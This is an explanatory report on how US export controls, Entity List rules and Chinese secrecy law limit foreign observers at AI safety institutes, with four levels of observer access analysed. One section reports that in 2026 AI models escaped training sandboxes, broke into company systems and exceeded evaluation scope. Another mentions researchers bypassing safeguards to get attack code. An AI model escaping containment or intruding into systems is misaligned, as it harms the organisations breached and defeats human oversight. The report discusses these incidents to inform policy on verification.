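# US and Chinese laws that keep foreign observers out of government AI laboratories

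## What would a foreign observer in an AI safety institute need to see?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States set up the first two in late 2023, and other governments followed. One proposed way for the United States and China to verify limits on each other's risky AI work is to station observers, people whom one government sends to work inside another's institute and report on what happens there. Laws in both countries obstruct this, through export controls, rules on entering government laboratories, classification, and Chinese statutes on espionage and state secrets. How many of these restrictions apply depends on how much the observer needs to see.

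### The institutes

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurement standards and has almost no regulatory role. The department also runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, so CAISI and the office that would license its foreign visitors answer to the same secretary.

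Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It works closely with its American counterpart, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* records that the two institutes jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the institutes abroad. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, the group's website gives its role as representing China in dialogue and collaboration with foreign AI security research bodies. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, ends in the word for "network", and *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*,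 a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also describes a network of several existing institutions. Its membership and legal status remain unconfirmed, and it may have no legal existence apart from its members. Geopolitechs judged it fundamentally different from the existing institutes and took it as a hint that Beijing had not fully decided on its approach. An American sent to CnAISDA would therefore probably be placed at one of the member institutions, under that institution's security rules.

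### Why put a person in the room

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Such an agreement would presumably still allow safety research, much of which looks from outside like the work it forbids. Testers switch off a model's safeguards and push it as hard as they can to learn whether it can write a working cyberattack, and researchers who study deception sometimes train a model to deceive. A satellite image or an electricity bill shows a busy data center in either case. An observer who sits with the team for six months, reads the plans and follows what happens to the results can distinguish safety research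 from forbidden work much better, though not perfectly, since a better method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities may also help to build a stronger model.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 added a second reason. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI models escaped the environment they were training in that July, then broke into the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations that month, and models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond the intended scope of safety evaluations. A government that sees only the attack traffic cannot easily tell a test gone wrong from a hostile operation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Christopher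 LaRoche's warning that the two countries lack shared criteria for such events, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An observer on site could tell their government which it was, but this would help only if the government believed them.

Observers are one of several proposed ways to verify AI agreements. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists others, including whistleblower programs, AI systems that could check a rival's computing work without leaking sensitive data, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular use of AI is safe. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favors human inspectors because states could place them right away, while the privacy-preserving tools may need years of research. Its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, would put US and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with read-only access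 to corporate communications and worklogs. An observer at a government institute would be a more modest and weaker check, because the institutes mostly test models that companies have built. An observer at CAISI could vouch for CAISI's work but for very little of what OpenAI does inside the company.

Hosts also have good reason to be wary of observers. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, the senior US export control attaché in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended talks with China by arguing that they let Washington see Chinese successes, failures and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could cite the same argument as a strong reason not to admit an American observer.

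### Four levels of access

How far inside the observer has to get depends on the question at hand. It helps to separate four levels.

**Level 1** covers meetings and tests of published models. The observer and the hosts might download the same open model, ask it the same questions about nerve agents, and compare how often each team scored its answers as refusals. Because anyone could obtain the model, the hosts reveal little beyond their scoring method.

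At **Level 2**, the observer watches or uses an unreleased model without seeing its insides. The typical task is watching a cyber test. Staff place the model in a simulated company network, cut off from the internet, and instruct it to reach a particular file. The observer reads the model's commands, may type in some instructions, and notes whether it reaches the file. She does not see the code, how staff removed the safeguards, or the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run the model). She can still learn technical details from the test. For example, if the model finds a new way through a firewall, she sees how it did so.

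**Level 3** means inspection of weights, source code or sensitive test materials. To check whether a project logged as safety research really is safety research, an observer would read the training code. The observer would also check a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the model being tested is the one in the records. An institute's confidential pathogen questions also fall under Level 3, even when the institute uses them to test a published model.

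**Level 4** is classified tests. Officials with security clearances might work in a secure room, comparing a model's answers with a secret answer key to check whether it reveals nuclear weapons design information.

The proposals aim to tell honest safety research from disguised capability research. Level 1 access helps people get to know each other but provides almost no evidence for that purpose. Level 2 lets an observer learn about the model, but only level 3 lets them see the research itself. Level 3 includes weights and source code, which companies and governments guard more closely than anything except classified material. Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem and eased it with managed access, meaning inspection rules that let a host hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspector's question.

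### What Washington and Beijing were discussing in 2026

By the end of November 2026, the official US-China talks on AI had barely reached level 1, and public accounts of their agenda do not mention observers or inspections.

The talks grew out of the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) cites a source who said Washington had floated asking US and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This is close to the opposite of sending an observer, since the laboratories would monitor themselves.

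On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Chip export controls were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so trade negotiators were handling AI for the time being.

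A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two leaders turned this into an agreement. They established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the White House now calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would presumably object to a standing foreign inspectorate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more that same week, asking the UN Security Council for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*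 (Roytburg, 2026).

Expectations for November were a little more technical. Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods as well as setting up the alert channel, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, and a conversation about testing methods is level 1 work. The Chinese side's list, in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, had three items:

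- a common grading of AI risks
- rules on which incidents each side must report, how fast, and what follows if it does not
- a place for AI governance in wider exchanges that give more countries a voice

EconoTimes reported on November 17 that neither government had announced who would staff the alert channel or when the November round would take place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on the next topics for the US-China AI dialogue, still described the next round as due that month. No account of a separate session had appeared by early December. The two leaders planned to meet again at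 the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western scholars, set out three complementary approaches to checking AI commitments: oversight, mathematical proof, and controls built into computing infrastructure. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing. Observers would fit most naturally under oversight. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favors a smaller approach he calls "AI safety in parallel".

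### Three imagined observers

The law treats people differently according to passport and employer, so it is easier to follow with particular people in mind.

The first is a Chinese national whom Beijing sends to CAISI for six months. She has no US residence permit, remains on a Chinese government payroll and writes a monthly report home. Those reports are the reason for sending her, and also the part of her posting that US law has most reason to restrict.

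The second is a British official on secondment to CAISI from the AI Security Institute, the most realistic of the three cases. In April 2024 the US and British governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would test models together and explore exchanges of staff. A partnership between Britain and Canada announced the next month also provided for secondments. The memorandum does not guarantee exchanges, and neither arrangement gives a visitor a right to see any particular model. Still, the British official has an existing framework for his visit, and the Chinese observer has none. Comparing the two cases shows whether a rule restricts foreigners in general or is specific to China.

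The third is an American CAISI employee who goes to work at a laboratory in the Chinese network. Chinese law governs what she may see and write down there. American law still applies to her, so she may need permission to tell her hosts about CAISI's methods.

### Which rule outranks which

Whether a rule could change for any of these three depends on the kind of rule. In the United States, the order is roughly as follows.

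| Instrument | Who makes or changes it | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | Override the Constitution; many treaties also need a statute before US courts will apply them |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Override the Constitution |
| Regulation | A federal agency, under powers that a statute gives it | Contradict the statute |
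| Executive order | The president alone | Contradict a statute, or by itself rewrite an agency's regulation |
| Agency policy | The head of the agency | Contradict anything above it |
| Single license | Licensing officials, for one applicant and one purpose | Go beyond what the regulation allows |

Treaties and federal statutes have equal rank, and when they conflict, US courts apply the later one. Most American agreements with foreign governments are not treaties in this sense. The president makes them under his own powers or with authority from Congress, and an agreement that rests on his own powers alone cannot override a statute. The April 2024 memorandum with Britain ranks lower still because it only states intentions, and a summit fact sheet does not change any rule by itself. State law ranks below all valid federal law, so California cannot waive a federal export rule. That limits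 what the state could do to act on state senator Jerry McNerney's suggestion to 玉渊谭天 that California could go first in building trust with China.

A rule set by statute can still be easy to get past. Some statutes forbid something but let an official grant exceptions, so a single license is enough and Congress never hears of it. Other statutes allow no exceptions, and then even a willing president can do nothing unless Congress votes to change the law.

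China's hierarchy of laws is similar on paper. Laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee rank above administrative regulations issued by the State Council (the cabinet), which rank above ministry rules. Ministries also grant individual approvals. The constitution does not specify where treaties rank, but under some statutes a treaty prevails if the two conflict. The Communist Party's leadership is outside this hierarchy and can change most of it, so a rule that looks fixed may change quickly once the leadership wants it to, and an approval may be withdrawn just as quickly.

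## When does showing something to a foreign visitor count as an export from the United States?

A host at CAISI could break US export law by talking to a foreign visitor. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods shipped and files sent abroad, as well as a conversation in a Maryland office if it is about controlled technology and a foreigner is present. The law treats that conversation as an export to the foreigner's country, and exporters call it a deemed export.

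The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the regulations and issues the licenses, gives the reason for the rule in its *Deemed Export FAQs*. It says that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working "side-by-side in a laboratory". The Bureau had in mind foreign engineers employed by a company, but the description applies equally to an observer's six months at CAISI.

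### How a conversation becomes an export

Section 734.13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports to include sharing technology or source code, but not object code, with a foreign person in the United States.

Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, where use includes operating and repairing it. The regulations do not cover information outside this definition. If a tester tells the Chinese observer that a model refused 70 of 100 dangerous requests, the result is worth reporting home, but it is probably not technology, because nobody needs it to build or run the model.

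Source code is a program as people write it, and object code is the compiled version that a computer runs. A foreign observer in the United States can run a compiled program without this counting as an export, but letting her read its source code can be an export. Mailing the compiled program to Beijing would be an ordinary export. The distinction between source and object code roughly matches the one between level 3 and level 2 access, which makes it easier to design a lawful level 2 visit.

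Under section 734.15, technology or source code is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting something, visually or otherwise, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that the inspection must actually reveal the technology. Some commenters wanted the word "actually" added to the regulation, but the Bureau thought the intent was already clear. Seeing a piece of equipment briefly may reveal nothing, so an observer may walk past a rack of servers if she learns no technology from it. Theoretical access to a file is not a release either, though the host would want access logs to prove that the observer never opened it.

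Anyone who uses a password to obtain controlled technology, for themselves or someone else, needs the same authorization as for an export. A host who gives someone a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release also needs authorization.

The rule applies to all foreigners in the United States except permanent residents and protected persons, such as refugees. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security specifically includes diplomats, so an observer's official status does not exempt her. A release to her counts as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, the Bureau treats an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain as British.

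If the Chinese observer had become a permanent resident of Britain last year, a release to her would ordinarily count as an export to Britain. When a person's status is uncertain, the Bureau looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, and a Chinese government salary would presumably weigh heavily. If the British institute seconded an Indian citizen who was in Britain on a temporary work visa, CAISI would have to treat releases to him as exports to India, whatever the two institutes had agreed.

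### What falls outside the regulations

The regulations do not apply to unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain without limits on sharing it further. Section 734.7 gives websites, libraries and open conferences as examples of public sources, and the Bureau noted in 2016 that copyright does not count as such a limit. Hosts can therefore discuss a published paper on safety testing with anyone, but a test set that CAISI shares only with vetted researchers who promise to keep it confidential would not qualify as published. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

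Section 734.8 exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research by a federal agency's scientists still qualifies if their papers go through the agency's normal review before publication. This matters for CAISI because it is part of NIST, which publishes a great deal.

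This exclusion covers the results of research but not the confidential material used to produce them. If a company lends CAISI an unreleased model for a study that CAISI will publish, the findings may fall outside the regulations, but the company's confidential material remains subject to them. Results also lose the exclusion if the team later decides to withhold them. Suppose a team plans to publish a new method for testing whether models can write cyberattacks, and the Chinese observer attends its meetings. The team then finds that the method works alarmingly well and decides to keep it private. From then on, the method is subject to the regulations, and the observer's next meeting may require a license. The exclusion is therefore least useful for dangerous findings, which an observer would most want to see.

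Section 734.10 excludes some technology that people share to develop a technical standard, if the standard is public or they intend to publish it. American and Chinese testers working on a common way to grade AI risks, which is on the Chinese list for the November talks, might use this exclusion to exchange unpublished methods. The exclusion mostly covers technology under the lightest controls, along with some encryption and spacecraft items. Sensitive cyber tools and methods for producing pathogens would generally not qualify.

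### When a release needs a license

Almost everything in the United States is subject to the regulations, including ordinary office software. Being subject to them does not by itself mean that an export needs a license, and section 734.2 warns against confusing the two.

The answer depends partly on the item's classification. The Commerce Control List has numbered entries for sensitive items, each with reasons for control, such as national security or the spread of biological weapons. A chart shows which destinations require a license for each reason. Items subject to the regulations but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most can go to most countries without a license. For a deemed export, the host asks whether sending the same technology to the visitor's country would require a license. Separate rules cover who the recipient is and what they will do with the technology, especially where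 weapons or military intelligence are involved.

Technology for advanced AI chips, the subject of the best-known American controls on China, is an exception. *Regional stability*, section 742.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, excludes deemed exports from the main license requirements for advanced chips and the technology behind them. Under those provisions, an American engineer could explain the design of a restricted chip to a Chinese colleague in California without a license, but would need one to email the same design to Shanghai. The exclusion presumably exists because American chip companies employ many foreign engineers.

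For certain quantum technology and an advanced transistor design, the exclusion is limited and generally leaves out Chinese nationals, apart from some who already had their jobs in September 2024. A separate control applies to model weights. It has a narrow exclusion for regular employees of companies from certain countries, which would not cover an observer.

### Three tests and two passports

Suppose the Chinese observer works for a ministry in Beijing that is not on any American restricted list, and the British official has only ever held British citizenship. CAISI wants to show them an open-weight model test, a cyber test tool and a biological test protocol. Leaving special permissions aside, the results are roughly as follows.

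| What the observer sees | Chinese observer | British observer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: answers from a published model | No license | No license |
| Level 2: the cyber tool running | Usually no license, unless controlled code or know-how appears on screen | Same test, with fewer items needing a license |
| Level 3: the cyber tool's source code | License likely if the tool is on the control list | An exception for cybersecurity items may cover him |
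| Level 3: a biological answer key containing production methods | License for pathogens on the control list | No license, except for two toxins |

In the open-weight test, the only new material is the hosts' scoring guide. If CAISI plans to publish the guide, the regulations do not cover it. Otherwise, the guide may still not count as technology, and if it does, it would probably be EAR99.

The cyber tool is harder to classify. It may be a simple program that sets up a fake company network and records what the model does there. It may also contain software for generating attacks and delivering them to a target. The control list has entries for software specially designed to do that and for related technology. A host who is unsure can ask the Bureau for a classification or an advisory opinion.

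An observer who watches the tool run does not see its source code, but she may see code that the model writes during the test. If the model writes a script that breaks through a firewall and she reads it, she has inspected source code. Whether that needs a license depends on how the Bureau would classify the script, which nobody can know until the model has written it. CAISI could hide the commands and show only whether the attack succeeded, but the observer could then verify less for herself.

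At level 3, the cyber entries also apply to the British official. However, License Exception ACE, a standing permission for cybersecurity items, generally covers government users in countries such as Britain but not those in countries such as China.

The rules for British and Chinese visitors differ most clearly for biological material. Section 742.2 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* requires a license for technology for producing listed pathogens, unless it goes to a member of the Australia Group, countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological weapons. The group includes Britain but not China. Technology for producing either of two toxins requires a license for every country, including Britain.

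Much of a test protocol would fall outside these controls. Questions drawn from textbooks are public, and a model's score is not a method for making anything. The sensitive part is the answer key, if it explains unpublished steps that a person would need to produce the pathogen. The model's own answers could also be sensitive at level 2, because an unreleased model with its safeguards off might give the observer a correct and unpublished production method. Reading that method would probably count as a release.

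The Bureau would have to deny CAISI a license to show the Chinese observer the answer key if it found that the release could make a material contribution to a biological weapon. It would also consider the stated purpose, the risk of diversion, any assurances from Beijing, and a further policy specific to China. A purpose of preventing AI-assisted weapons would help the application but might not outweigh the other factors.

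### What changes if the observer's employer is on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organizations and people, and exports to them need licenses beyond those the usual rules require. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote.

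At least one founding member of China's AI safety network is affected. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names eight founding bodies of CnAISDA:

- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the China Center for Information Industry Development
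- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- Peking University
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University

The committee added the Beijing Academy in March 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the academy had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernization, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defense. Exports to it of any item subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items, now need a license, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The academy objected, describing AI as a resource that humanity shares, and asked to be removed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). A host would need to check the other seven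 bodies by name, alias and address before inviting anyone from them.

The listing also affects what the academy's employees can be shown in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated in November 2025, explains that releasing source code or technology in the United States to someone who works for or represents a listed body may need a license as a deemed export. An older answer in the *Deemed Export FAQs* covers an Indian researcher on sabbatical from a listed organization who wants to join an American company's training program, where the company will discuss technology that it could otherwise share with Indians freely. The company must apply for a license, because the researcher still works for the listed organization and a transfer to him counts as a transfer to his employer. A researcher seconded from the Beijing Academy to CAISI would be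 in much the same position.

The restrictions do not cover students, who are not part of a university in the way employees are, or former employees, although the Bureau wants hosts to look closely at both groups. Beijing could therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing someone who actually works for an unlisted body. A front or agent for the academy would still be restricted. CnAISDA is a difficult case because it is a network that includes the academy. On a strict reading, someone who works at an unlisted university but formally represents CnAISDA might represent the academy too.

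The Entity List's license requirements do not apply to material outside the regulations, and the Bureau confirms this for fundamental research with listed universities. The exclusion for standards work therefore matters more for an academy employee than for an unlisted Chinese observer. The unlisted observer could usually receive EAR99 technology without a license anyway, but the academy employee could do so only through an exclusion of this kind.

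The Entity List also affects Americans who go to work in China. If an American's host laboratory were the Beijing Academy, she could need a license to explain an unpublished CAISI testing method to her new colleagues, and her application could face a presumption of denial. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* warns the staff of that Energy Department laboratory in California that in many cases the Bureau's policy is to deny such licenses.

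### Applying for a license, and the cost of not having one

For people and technology under the ordinary rules, a license is a realistic option. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated policy is to approve deemed-export applications that meet set conditions. The applicant sends a letter explaining the planned release, the foreigner's resume, and a technology control plan showing how it will keep the person away from everything else. The plan should cover physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks, with evidence that management supports it. CAISI would have to think through much of this for any observer, even one who didn't need a license.

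Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Bureau can also take away a violator's right to export. Civil liability does not require intent, so a careless disclosure in a meeting could lead to a civil penalty.

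### The exception for government programs

CAISI may not need a license, because License Exception GOV allows certain government exports without one. The exception is set out in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Paragraph (b)(2)(ii) covers exports by a US agency for its own official use, or to carry out a US government program with foreign governments. The program must be authorized by law and subject to the president's control by means other than export licensing. CAISI's contractors can also rely on the paragraph when they work in its building or under the direct supervision of its staff.

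Nothing in the paragraph excludes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* closes most license exceptions to China for advanced chips and controlled model weights but leaves paragraph (b) of GOV open. If a US-China observer program qualified, CAISI could in principle show the Chinese observer the cyber tool's source code, or even the biological answer key, without a license.

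It is uncertain whether an AI observer program would qualify. The Bureau has determined that agreements NASA makes under its Space Act meet the test, but it has made no comparable determination for an AI observer program. The September 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi is mostly a promise to talk, which is a weak basis for showing someone source code. A written agreement on observers, backed by a statute that lets CAISI carry it out, would be a much stronger one.

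The paragraph also does not authorize an agency to make an export that another statute or administrative provision prohibits. If Congress has barred an agency from working with China, or if the material is classified, those restrictions still apply. GOV generally does not cover an employee of the Beijing Academy either, because license exceptions are mostly unavailable for organizations on the Entity List unless their entries provide for them, and the academy's entry does not. The Bureau can suspend or revoke any license exception without notice, so an observer's access could end in the middle of a visit.

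GOV is harder for companies to use than for agencies. A company showing its own tools to the observer on the government's behalf would need a contract with an agency, written authorization from the agency's head or a delegate, and an agreement already in operation. Even then, the relevant paragraph excludes items under chemical and biological weapons controls. It would be simpler for CAISI to obtain the material and show it to the observer.

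Britain can also use paragraph (c), which covers what the regulations call cooperating governments. These are the governments of a group of partner countries, Singapore and Taiwan, but not China. Paragraph (c) does not require a joint program, but it excludes cybersecurity items, most serious encryption items and several other categories, so it would not cover the cyber tool. It is also written for items that a partner government's agency will use within a partner's territory, so it fits material sent to the AI Security Institute in London better than a conversation with a British official in Maryland. Paragraph (d) specifically permits chemical weapons inspectors to learn controlled technology at the sites they visit, but AI observers have no similar permission.

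Permission to show the Chinese observer technology in Maryland does not necessarily cover her monthly report to Beijing. Showing her the technology is a deemed export, but sending it to Beijing is an actual export. The chip rules, for example, exempt the first and control the second. GOV would not obviously help, because paragraph (b)(2)(ii) applies to exports that an agency makes or receives, and she would be sending the report herself. CAISI could not solve this simply by forwarding the report, because the exception is unavailable when an agency acts as a transmittal agent for someone outside the US government. She could still report scores, impressions and published methods. For anything more technical, CAISI might write a joint report with her and send it as part of the program, but Beijing would then be relying on an account that the Americans had helped to write.

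## Do US export controls reach AI models themselves?

Until January 2025, no entry on the Commerce Control List named AI models. The Biden administration added one in its last week in office, in a regulation on chip exports known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department later deleted that entry. For eighteen days in June 2026, the department also imposed a far broader control on two named models, which it has never had to defend in court.

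### Classification 4E091

The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) if training had taken 10^26 operations or more, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, the control also applied to fine-tuned versions and to weights trained abroad in data centers that ran on controlled American chips. Companies based in a short list of countries could receive the weights without a license if they stored them securely and outside China. License applications for China itself would have faced a presumption of denial, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

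Most exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it later, and not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement was a press release, and a regulation stays in force until the agency publishes an amendment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule therefore remained law but went unenforced for the next eighteen months, and the law firm Pillsbury described companies as left to make their own risk-based decisions about complying.

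This explains why accounts from the period disagree. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay from the summer of 2026, treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025. Miller & Chevalier pointed out at about the same time that the rule had not been formally rescinded, and the online edition of the regulations still listed 4E091 in April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to complete the rescission. It sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

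On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which adds that the Bureau had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that 4E091 is among the deletions. An investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), lists the related provisions also removed, including the license requirement for weights, the control on weights trained abroad and the definition of "model weights". So the separate control on weights that older copies of section 742.6 still show, with its narrow exclusion for some companies' employees, no longer applies. The interim rule is already in force, but the Bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still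 amend it.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, instead of enforcing 4E091, which was still on the books, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a license for a stated export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

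The reason for the letter is disputed. According to public reports, another American company had told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could get them to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other models already on the market could do the same things. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this with it.

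Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web (2026) called them the company's two most capable models. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

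The first letter made no distinction between countries, so a British official testing Fable 5 at CAISI that month would have been in the same position as a Chinese one. This is unusual in export control, where restrictions normally depend mostly on the destination country. Even the exemption for Mythos 5 might not have helped the British official, since it applied to employees of the trusted partners and he would still have worked for the British government.

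### The two powers Commerce relied on

The department cited two legal grounds. The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. §4817(b)(1), lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the Bureau tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

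The second ground, a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian accountant, and the department did not specify in the letter which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave the Bureau some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in every country.

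This part of the department's theory would fit much better if the observer were paid by the Chinese government and wrote a monthly report to Beijing. The department could plausibly say that her reports might end up with a military intelligence service. A letter that named only her, or only Chinese nationals, would avoid the strongest objection to the June letter, but it would still rely on the other part of the theory, that letting someone use a model exports it.

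### Is using a model a release?

That theory holds only if the regulations control the model and giving a person access to it counts as sending or releasing it to them.

Mayer Brown believes that before June, Commerce had never treated a model as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. A model can count as technology only if people need it to develop, produce or use some item, and the department named no such item for Mythos or Fable. The definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word there has nothing to do with AI.

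Harvard Law Review adds that the exclusion for published software might cover a model that the public can already use. This defense is hard to reconcile with the critics' main argument, that using a model does not give the user the model itself. If that argument is right, offering the model to millions of users does not publish it either. Anthropic has kept the weights secret throughout.

Most of the dispute is over the second step, which for a foreign person inside the United States is whether using the model counts as a release. Someone who uses Fable types a prompt and gets an answer, but does not see the weights, architecture or code. Since merely potential access does not count, Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this exchange a release.

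For a person abroad, the question is whether anything has left the country. The Bureau addressed a similar question in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company may host ordinary commercial software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely without exporting anything, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Companies have built their businesses on these opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June. The Bureau can reverse an advisory opinion, but it had not announced any change before it wrote to Anthropic.

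Commerce's best reply is probably to point to the risk of distillation, which is training a new model on another model's answers. A rival who sends enough questions can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this to its models, so it would have struggled to dismiss the danger in court.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models with compiled programs. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility does not make access to a compiled program a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one. This is persuasive when applied to foreigners inside the United States, but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code overseas is an export. For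 those users, the critics have to rely on the fact that the model stays on the server.

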